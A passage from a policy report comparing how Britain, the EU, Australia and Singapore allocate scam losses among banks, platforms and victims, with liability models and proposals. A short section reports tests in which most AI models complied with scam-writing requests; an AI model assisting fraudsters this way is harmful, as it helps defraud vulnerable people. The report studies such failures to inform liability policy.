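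A Nebraska law enacted in April 2026 may provide an early test. It requires social media companies to verify advertisers, investigate users' fraud claims and remove fraudulent ads within five business days, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Nebraska enacts law to curb social media scams* (2026). The original bill treated a platform's failure to regulate fraudulent ads as a deceptive trade practice, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill, calling its requirements unworkable and saying they could harm small businesses and undermine existing work against fraud (CCIA, 2026). If a platform challenges the law, the advertiser checks seem more likely to survive than the duty to remove ads.

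## What duties have other countries imposed?

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most scam victims, and losses to the scams the rules cover have fallen by about a fifth. The European Union and Australia have drawn up rules that could also make platforms pay towards losses, but these don't apply yet. Singapore can order a platform to act against scams and fine it if it disobeys, but the fines are small and don't go to victims.

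### Refunds from British banks

A customer in Britain who is tricked into sending money by bank transfer can usually claim it back from their own bank. The receiving bank then covers half the refund. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank may deduct up to £100. The customer has to show that a scammer deceived them, but not that either bank made a mistake.

The rules apply only to transfers between UK accounts. They exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between two accounts in the customer's own name, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026; APP stands for "authorised push payment"). These exclusions matter because investment scammers often have victims first open a cryptocurrency account and move their savings into it.

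A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly careless, for instance by ignoring a specific warning. Neither this exception nor the £100 deduction applies if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from that scam. Old age alone doesn't count as vulnerability, but dementia or a recent bereavement can.

In the policy's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that fell within the rules, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). When scams outside the rules are included, the share refunded rose from 54% before the policy to 65% afterwards. It also ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, although some of that gap comes from differences in how they keep records.

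### Did the refunds reduce fraud?

Refunds were also meant to give banks a reason to stop more scams. Frontier Economics, a consultancy the regulator hired to evaluate the policy, compared 2023 with the first year of mandatory refunds, using data from 19 firms that handle 95% of transfers. Annual losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million. Losses per £1 million transferred fell by about 36%, from £181 to £116.

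The rules took effect for every firm on the same day, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and relied partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money for their size cut it by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with liability causing the fall, because the worst firms had the most to lose from paying half of each refund.

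But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next anyway, and firms with unusually good figures tend to get worse. The results for outgoing scam payments partly fit this pattern. Among the five firms with the lowest rates, the change ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. This effect can't easily explain why the total fell, however. Banks also said in interviews the policy had led them to strengthen their controls, though they gave other reasons too, such as keeping customers' trust.

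Some scammers may have switched to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses from personal accounts to scams involving international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the policy caused that whole increase of £39 million, the net fall in losses would be only £34 million a year. Firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra prevention and administration, so the policy would then cost more than it saved. Attributing the whole increase to the policy is pessimistic, though, and the two sets of figures date scams differently. Fraud might also have grown without the policy, in which case the 21% understates its effect.

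The evaluation provides little evidence about investment scams, which cause the largest losses among older Americans. To compare the two periods fairly, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Refundee, a company that represents victims, found that investment scams took 18 months on average to come to light in its 594 cases, though these may be unusually slow. Victims could also lose their refunds because of such delays, since they must normally report a scam within 13 months. Late reports also help explain why UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded more claims in 2025 while the evaluation found less fraud. Many of those claims probably concerned older scams.

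There is no clear sign that refunds have made people careless. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. Neither figure is strong evidence. Banks said the caution rule was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund policy existed, so it could not have made the rest careless.

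Critics call the system an "expensive refund mechanism", according to Payment Expert (2026). But the total firms pay in refunds hasn't risen so far, because the fall in fraud has offset the higher refund rate.

### Britain's duties on scam advertising

Platforms pay nothing towards these refunds, but they have separate duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires the largest social networks and search engines to use proportionate systems to prevent users from encountering fraudulent ads. Social networks must also take such ads down quickly once they know about them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, 10% of 2025 revenue would be about $20 billion.

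None of this applies to scam ads yet. Ofcom published draft codes in July 2026, and its *Consultation* (2026) closed on 2 October. The draft contains 40 measures, and Ofcom has promised final codes by mid-2027, according to Slaughter and May (2026). The advertising duties can't start until those codes are in place, more than three years after Parliament passed the Act. Even then, a fine would not compensate the people who lost money.

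### The European Union's narrower refund

EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December. The refund rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

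The main new refund right applies only when a scammer poses as the customer's own bank and uses what appears to be the bank's phone number, email address, website or app. The bank must repay the full amount if the victim tells it promptly and reports the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it may refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

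A customer who pays a fake investment adviser has no such right to a refund. The Council of the EU (2026) argues in the text's explanatory recitals that refunding every fraudulent payment would cost banks too much and might make customers less vigilant. Member states may adopt more generous rules.

Banks would also have to refund a transfer if they didn't correctly check that the recipient's name matched the account. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that a bank without appropriate fraud prevention will have to cover customers' losses. Someone who paid a fake adviser might therefore still recover the money but, unlike a British victim, would have to show that the bank's systems were inadequate.

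The regulation would give vulnerable customers some help, but no separate right to a refund. Under its terms, anyone deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent should consider known characteristics that made the customer easier to defraud. It also encourages banks to help vulnerable victims report the fraud to the police.

### When a European platform would have to pay

If a platform knowingly left fraudulent content up and a bank refunded a customer who lost money as a result, the platform would owe the bank money. Linklaters describes this as liability to the bank, not to the victim. According to Freshfields, negotiators discussed wider liability for technology companies but did not adopt it.

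The platform is therefore liable only if the bank refunds the victim, and many victims won't get a refund. Suppose ten users report a deepfake ad for a fake investment and the platform ignores every report. A victim who then pays the fake adviser usually has no right to a refund, so the bank has nothing to recover from the platform.

Another gap is that the platform owes nothing for losses that occur before it is warned about the ad. The text directs banks to notify a platform when they can trace a fraudulent payment to a specific item online, which should produce more warnings. But scammers often run many copies of an ad, and a platform might argue that a warning about one did not make it aware of the others.

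The regulation would also require the largest platforms and search engines to ask financial advertisers for proof of authorisation before running their ads. Platforms would have to make their best efforts to check the information with automated tools, but would not have to monitor everything advertisers offer. Google already requires similar proof across the EU.

### The Commission's case against Meta

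The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took until 3 December 2026 to reach the preliminary view that Meta had broken the Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. The Commission said millions of these ads had received billions of views in the EU. It also found that Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures, and had failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

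Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue, far more than Meta's staff had expected. Victims would not receive the fine, but the Act separately allows users to seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach. A final decision against Meta could make such claims easier to prove.

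Besides scrutinizing Meta, the European Commission has asked Apple, Booking.com, Google and Microsoft how they manage the risk of financial scams (*Commission requests information under Digital Services Act*, 2025). A request for information comes much earlier in the process than a preliminary finding.

### Australia's duties for banks, phone companies and platforms

In May 2026 the Australian government named banking, telecommunications and key digital platforms as the first sectors under its Scams Prevention Framework, according to the Australian Treasury (2026). Companies in these sectors had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free dispute service, by 1 September. Most other duties begin on 31 March 2027, and the rest should follow by the end of that year, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the country's financial regulator.

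Each company will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A company that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach, and victims can sue it for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Unlike in Britain, victims will generally have a right to compensation only if a company has done something wrong.

The Australian government has proposed an exception that would automatically reimburse victims with verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. If Australian losses resemble American ones, this would help most older victims but cover only a small share of the money lost, because a few very large losses make up most of the total.

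For larger losses, the bank, the phone company and the platform may each blame the others. A single dispute service will handle complaints about all three, so victims shouldn't need to go to a different body for each. Proving fault may still be difficult, because only the platform knows how its software rated the advertiser. Companies must also try to identify and warn the people scammers are most likely to target, but the framework doesn't give those people a separate right to a refund.

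It is too early to measure the effects of these duties, but Australia could already penalise banks under existing law. Its financial regulator, ASIC, obtained a A$35 million penalty from a retail bank over failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

### Singapore's shared losses and separate orders

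Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It gives banks and mobile networks specific duties against phishing and expects them to pay victims when they breach those duties, according to Allen & Gledhill (2024). The bank is considered first and bears the loss if it failed in a duty, such as sending an alert about a transaction. If the bank met its duties but the mobile network failed to block a fraudulent text message, the network pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss, regardless of age or health.

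Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers only unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, as the telecoms regulator explained when it proposed the scheme (IMDA, 2023). Someone who gives a password to a fake bank website may be covered, but someone who personally transfers money to a fake adviser is not. Platforms don't contribute to victims' compensation.

One duty of Singapore's banks is to intervene when a scammer rapidly empties an account. According to Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026), the rule applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours. It therefore doesn't cover losses of S$25,000 or less, and a customer with S$30,000 could lose nearly all of it without triggering the check.

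Separate orders under Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, issued in September 2025 and January 2026, require Meta to protect people whom scammers impersonate. If Meta fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court can fine it up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction, according to Malay Mail (2025). At its 2025 revenue, Meta takes in S$1 million about every two minutes. Taiwan's threat to fine Meta for every unverified scam ad put far more money at risk.

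Reported scams in Singapore fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. Most of the fall came from five companies that the Act covers, including Meta, TikTok and Telegram:

| Scam cases | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving the five companies | 31,184 | 19,787 | −37% |
| All others | 20,317 | 17,521 | −14% |

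The larger fall at the five companies suggests that pressure on platforms helped. Cases also fell elsewhere, so there is no sign that scammers simply moved. But the first order to Meta can explain little of the fall, because it came in late September and protected only certain officials. Earlier checks on advertisers and marketplace sellers may have mattered more. The rules for banks also began just before 2025, so comparing the two years can't separate their effect from that of the platform rules. These are also counts of cases, and the money lost may have changed differently.

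### One loss of 20,000 under four sets of rules

Suppose a 74-year-old widow sees a deepfake ad in which a politician recommends an investment. An "adviser" befriends her by phone, and she transfers 20,000 in local currency to an account in her own country. A month later, she realises it was a scam and immediately tells her bank. Several users had already reported the ad, but the platform had left it up. Her bank and the recipient's bank had both followed their procedures.

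| | Refund in December 2026 | Refund once the planned rules apply | What the platform would owe towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £19,900 to £20,000 | The same | Nothing |
| EU | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Nothing to the bank, unless the bank refunds her |
| Australia | No right under the new framework | Up to A$20,000 if a company breached its duties | Compensation if it breached its duties |
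| Singapore | Nothing under the framework | No planned change | Nothing |

(The last column leaves out fines and any damages that she might win in an ordinary lawsuit, including one under the Digital Services Act.)

If the adviser had told her to move the money through a cryptocurrency account in her own name, her British bank would usually owe her nothing. If he had posed as her bank and called from what looked like its number, the future EU rules would entitle her to the full €20,000. Her bank could then try to recover that money from the platform, but would have to show that the ignored ad had led to the payment.

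In Singapore, repayment would depend partly on whether she made the transfer herself. If she had instead entered her password on a fake bank website and the scammer had made the transfer, her bank would have to repay S$20,000 if it had breached one of its duties.

The platform's decision to ignore the reports would matter most in Australia, where she could base her claim on it. In Britain it would not change who pays. The two banks would each refund about £10,000, although neither had done anything wrong and the platform had been paid to show her the ad.

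## Who should bear the cost of a scam?

Scammers should pay for their scams, but victims can rarely find them or recover the money. Victims then bear the loss unless the law shifts it to a company that could have stopped the scam. Platforms can usually stop scam ads at the lowest cost, as banks can with large payments. That is a good reason to make both bear some of the loss, but a badly designed rule could shut out honest advertisers or take decisions away from competent older people.

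### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

The least-cost-avoider principle places a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, credits the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If a platform could prevent a loss with a $2 check and a bank would need $50 of work to prevent it, the platform should bear the loss, which gives it a reason to spend the $2. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. This test would not place the loss on a company that could easily stop a scam but can't tell that it is happening.

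Each party to a scam like Ruth's has different information and tools:

| | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The advertiser's account, web page, payments and complaints | Refuse the ad before anyone sees it | Doesn't see the later calls or the transfer |
| Victim's bank | The customer's usual payments | Delay a transfer and call the customer | Comes in at the last step, when the customer may insist |
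| Receiving bank | A new account that takes in large sums | Freeze the money | May have only hours |
| Telecom firm | Where a call enters its network | Block or label false numbers | Doesn't know what the caller says |
| AI developer | Requests from its own users | Refuse them or close the account | The scammer can switch to another model |
| Victim | The whole conversation | Stop at any time | Believes the scammer |

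The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, points out that no company sees the whole of an authorised payment scam, and recommends consumer education and closer cooperation between companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation* argues that users can usually avoid harm on social media at the lowest cost, though platforms are sometimes better placed to do so.

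A victim could stop a scam at no cost by hanging up, but only if she realised it was a scam. Training and warnings have only slightly improved people's ability to recognise fakes. Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, says education should supplement companies' responsibility, not replace it.

A platform that blocks a scam ad once protects everyone who would have seen it, whereas banks must catch each victim's payment separately. Banks are also poorly placed to stop small losses. Suppose that holding a payment costs $20 in staff time and inconvenience, and that a hold saves the money in half of the scams it catches. Holding $18,000 payments is then worthwhile if at least one in 450 is a scam, but holding $100 payments is worthwhile only if at least two in five are.

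Anne Boden, then head of Britain's Starling Bank, made a similar complaint in Computer Weekly's *Are banks overburdened with responsibility for money lost to online scams*. She said banks had become "the underwriter of all kinds of fraud", including fake shops on social media that take payment for trainers and disappear.

### Payment holds and trusted contacts

A short hold gives a bank time to check a transfer that it can't reverse. Winters supports the STOP Act, a bill on such holds, which a US House committee approved 51 to 0. He wants customers to get a decision by the end of the next business day because a longer hold could leave them without money they need.

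Speed matters. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team can freeze about half of the money at risk when cases reach it quickly enough, according to figures Winters cites. But only 642 of more than 201,000 complaints from older adults reached its freezing process in 2025, and it froze less than 0.5% of the losses older adults reported. The cases that arrive quickly may be easier than the rest, so reporting every case sooner might not save half the money. A hold has the advantage of not requiring a report first.

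Some other evidence suggests that interruptions help, including the declined payment that saved the 85-year-old physician's money and the survey GAO cited on third parties who stepped in. However, none of it compares customers whose banks held their payments with similar customers whose banks did not.

A one-day hold might not be enough for Ruth, who trusted Daniel after five weeks of calls. A trusted contact, someone the customer names in advance and the firm may call if it suspects exploitation, could help more. US brokerage firms have had to ask customers for one since 2018. Ruth's daughter was the one person who later stopped a payment, and the bank could have called her earlier if Ruth had named her as a contact.

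The contact a person names may be the thief, since relatives and other trusted people sometimes exploit older adults. It is therefore safer to let the contact receive warnings but not move money or approve transfers. The arrangement also does not help people who have nobody to name.

### Three liability rules for platforms

Suppose a platform earns 3 from each ad, and each unchecked ad causes an average of 10 in expected harm. For 2 an ad, the platform can check the ads and block the scams. In a batch of ten ads, nine are honest and one is a scam that would take 100 from its victims. The table shows the platform's income from the batch after any checks, fines and compensation:

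| Rule | Run all ads unchecked | Check all ads | Refuse all ads | Platform's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 30 | 7 | 0 | Run them unchecked |
| Fine of 1 per ad | 20 | 7 | 0 | Run them unchecked |
| Full liability | −70 | 7 | 0 | Check them |

Checking leaves the platform with 7, because the nine honest ads bring in 27 and the checks cost 20. Without liability, it would earn 23 more by skipping the checks, even though they would save victims 100. The fine reduces that advantage to 13, so the platform still skips the checks. It would start checking only if it expected to pay more than 23% of the harm.

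Full liability may therefore be too weak if victims don't claim all their losses. If they claimed for only a tenth, the platform would pay 10, the same as the small fine, and would again skip the checks. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) favours damages above the victim's loss where many victims can't sue or don't know whom to sue.

Meta estimated internally that it could face up to $1 billion in fines, but up to $9.3 billion in liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain, according to Reuters articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes.

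Meta's figure of $9.3 billion looks like a worst case. British losses to authorised payment scams were £450.7 million in 2024, according to The Payments Association (2026), a trade body for payment companies. If Meta's platforms were involved in 54% of that, as a regulator found for 2023, and people in the EU lost as much per head, the total would be roughly $2.5 billion a year. Meta's figure may allow for unreported losses or cover more than one year.

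Full liability can take several forms, which have different effects when a platform's checks on ads are imperfect. Under negligence, the platform pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under liability after notice, it pays only for losses that occur after someone reports the ad. Under strict liability for paid ads, it pays for losses from every scam ad it runs, however careful it was.

Suppose the checks catch only 80% of scams, and that 60 of the 100 in losses would occur before the first report:

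| Rule | Platform's best choice | Platform's income | Victims' expected losses, before compensation | Honest ads shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Run all ads unchecked | 30 | 100 | 9 |
| Liability after notice | Run all ads and remove the scam once reported | Just under 30 | 60 | 9 |
| Negligence | Check all ads | 7.6 | 20 | 9 |
| Strict liability | Refuse all ads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liability after notice does not protect people who pay before the first report. Strict liability prevents every loss in this example, but only by excluding nine honest advertisers. If the platform checked the ads, it would expect to pay 20 in compensation for scams it missed and would lose 12.4 overall. If each ad earned 5 instead of 3, the platform would make a profit of 6 after checking the ads and compensating the remaining victims. Under a negligence rule, those victims would get nothing.

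Some of these rules would be harder for courts to apply than others. Spier and Van Loo point out that negligence requires a judge to decide what a reasonable platform would have done, which is difficult when the technology keeps changing. Strict liability avoids that question but would probably produce many more lawsuits. They think negligence could be enough where reasonable care prevents most of the harm, and that a notice rule may suit scams that a platform can't easily detect.

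They also suggest that a platform can prevent harm more cheaply when its algorithms do more to decide what people see. This makes paid ads a better candidate for strict liability than ordinary posts, since the platform reviews each ad, takes money for it and helps choose its audience.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, use a mathematical model to study how much a platform should pay when its advertisers cause harm. If harmful advertisers could pay for all the damage they caused, platform liability would be unnecessary. If they can't, it may be best for the platform to cover only part of the remaining loss, since full liability could make it check advertisers too much. But the model reaches this result by counting harmful advertisers' profits as a benefit to society. While that makes sense for a risky but useful product, it makes little sense for a scam, where the profit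 is the victim's money.

The model also assumes that the platform can't charge suspected advertisers more. Hua and Spier say that such charges would increase the platform's incentive to keep those advertisers, so its liability would need to be higher. Meta's penalty bids are charges of this kind.

### Sharing the loss

British banks refund most victims of the scams that their rules cover, while platforms contribute nothing. In Finextra's *Two-thirds of all online shopping scams now start on Facebook and Instagram*, Liz Ziegler of Lloyds Banking Group argues that platforms therefore have no incentive to stop fraud. Lloyds says 68% of the fraud its customers report now starts on Meta's platforms, according to American Banker.

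Others argue that banks should pay too. The consumer group Which? campaigned for mandatory refunds for years before Britain adopted them (*MPs call for greater protections against scams*). Dahlgreen (2023) argues in *Catastrophic fraud loss lies where it falls?* that customers were paying for banks' inadequate analysis of transactions. In the United States, Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* says banks should help prevent scams on the payment service Zelle in return for public benefits such as federal deposit insurance.

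The Payments Association wants each industry to pay in proportion to how much fraud starts there, according to City AM's *Social media giants must do more to stamp out scam ads*. Retail Banker International reports that David Geale, of Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, accepts in principle that "you want some incentives" where fraud originates, but the origin can be hard to trace, as it would be in Ruth's case.

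Splitting a loss among too many companies can remove everyone's incentive to prevent it. In the first example, a platform that bore half of the loss of 100 would pay 50 if it ran the ads unchecked, so it would check them. If five companies shared the loss equally, the platform would pay only 20 and earn more by skipping the checks.

The Payments Association wants social media and telecom companies to pay Britain's Economic Crime Levy, a charge on businesses covered by money-laundering rules. This would raise money to fight fraud. But the levy is based on a company's size, so the amount a platform paid would not depend on how many scam ads it ran.

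### Objections and replies

Liability could lead platforms to reject honest advertisers, especially new and small ones with little history to check. Spier and Van Loo reply that platforms have a reason to avoid blocking honest customers, since they lose revenue when they do, and that negligence creates less pressure to overblock than strict liability does. In Hua and Spier's model, wrongful blocking is even a reason to increase liability, because the lost revenue makes a platform less willing to check ads. A hearing-aid shop that loses its account in its busiest week would still need a quick appeal to a person.

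The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Section 230's protection is especially important to small platforms. A small company may be unable to afford the checks or survive one large judgment. Legislators could limit the strictest duties to the largest platforms, as Britain's planned rules on scam ads do. But scammers might then move to smaller platforms.

Liability might also discourage innovation. Spier and Van Loo cite a 1993 study which found that manufacturers spent more on research as liability rose from low to moderate levels, but less when liability was high. Manufacturers in that period are only a rough guide to advertising platforms, but the study gives a reason to avoid extreme damages.

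The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "collateral censorship", in which platforms remove lawful speech to avoid legal risk. A rule that covers only paid ads would not apply to ordinary posts. It could still affect politics, because scammers imitate political ads. To avoid legal risk, a platform might reject a real candidate's ad about Social Security because it resembled a scam.

Another worry is that people who expect a refund will take less care. Consumer Choice Center's *Financial Fraud Crackdown Won't Protect Consumers From Scams* (2024) criticises a US bill on bank refunds for shielding customers from their own mistakes. Justia's *The Basic Economics of Tort Liability* notes that compensation can affect how careful potential victims are. There is no clear sign so far that Britain's refunds have made customers less careful, although many didn't know about them. Extra care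 also does little to protect people from fakes they can't recognise.

Most refund systems exclude customers who were extremely careless. *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law* (Braithwaite, 2026) finds that gross negligence is the most important practical limit on banks' duty to refund, but calls it a "slippery concept". A customer may not know whether she will lose her refund if she ignores a warning.

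Dishonest people could also invent losses. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank, warns that compulsory refunds could make this kind of fraud much more expensive for payment companies. British banks have rejected very few claims as invented, though they can't count the false claims they missed. If platforms were liable, a criminal could buy an ad, then have an accomplice pretend to lose money to it and claim compensation. Requiring proof of the click and the payment would make this harder but exclude some real victims who can't show which ad they saw.

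Companies may pass the cost of refunds on to their customers. In Britain, refunds cost about £4 a year for each adult, which most people could bear more easily than one victim could bear a loss of £20,000. Facebook's users don't pay for the service, so Facebook would be more likely to charge advertisers, who might then raise their own prices. Refunds spread the loss, but they don't get the money back from the scammer. Liability therefore does the most good when it leads companies to prevent scams.

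### Should AI developers pay?

Heiding and Lermen propose making AI developers liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Their tests give some support to a negligence claim, because safeguards varied widely. Four of the six models complied with at least one of the four kinds of request at least 70% of the time, while the other two were more cautious. If some developers can prevent most of this misuse, a court could reasonably ask why others didn't.

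A victim would struggle to prove which developer was responsible. Ruth has Claire's messages, but they don't show which model wrote them, or whether a person did. The scammer may have used several models, or one that runs on the scammer's own computer. A developer's records might show this, but Ruth wouldn't know which company to ask. She would also have to show that better safeguards would have prevented her loss, which would be hard because the scammer could have switched to another model.

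In a 1980 case about a harmful drug, California's highest court let victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer recover damages from several companies in proportion to each company's market share. If the same rule applied to chatbots, a careful developer with many users would pay for scams written with a careless rival's model, so the rule would do little to reward better safeguards.

A regulator could test models and fine developers whose safeguards fail, without having to trace any particular scam. Heiding and Lermen also suggest a legal duty to look for and stop misuse. That could catch an account that contains a list of victims, but it would mean more monitoring of everyone's conversations.

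Winters wants Congress to require voice-cloning companies to check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned. He reports that most of the six companies in a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment lacked basic protections such as this. The checks are probably cheap, but known losses to calls impersonating relatives are small compared with losses to investment scams.

Suppliers of other tools can be easier to hold responsible. Winters cites Epsilon, a marketing company that sold lists of vulnerable older Americans to scammers and agreed in 2021 to pay victims $127.5 million. Epsilon sold the lists directly to its customers, so the source of the lists was known.

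### Protection based on age

An age limit is easy for a bank to apply. US brokerage firms may already hold a withdrawal if they suspect exploitation of a customer aged 65 or over, or of a younger adult with an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests.

Holding every large payment by an older customer would be much more intrusive. If a tenth of older adults were especially vulnerable, as in the earlier illustration, the rule would delay payments by nine others for each person it was mainly meant to help. A competent woman of 75 might lose a house because her deposit arrived late, or have to explain to a bank clerk why she is giving money to her grandson. Age is also a poor guide to who needs help, as the Chicago experiment showed. Among Lloyds customers, fraud hits people aged 24 to 34 hardest.

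A bank could instead look for unusual payments by customers of any age and let customers choose extra protection. Beauceron Security's *The Scam Economy Is a Funnel* proposes a 24-hour delay on suspicious transactions, which customers could decline by giving up some or all of their right to a refund. This respects their choice, but Daniel would tell Ruth to decline the delay, and she might then lose both the protection and the refund.

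Customers could decide in advance whether to have the delay, and any change would take effect a week later, so a scammer couldn't get it removed during a call. Banks would need to ask again every few years, because someone who sensibly opts out at 70 may need the delay at 80.
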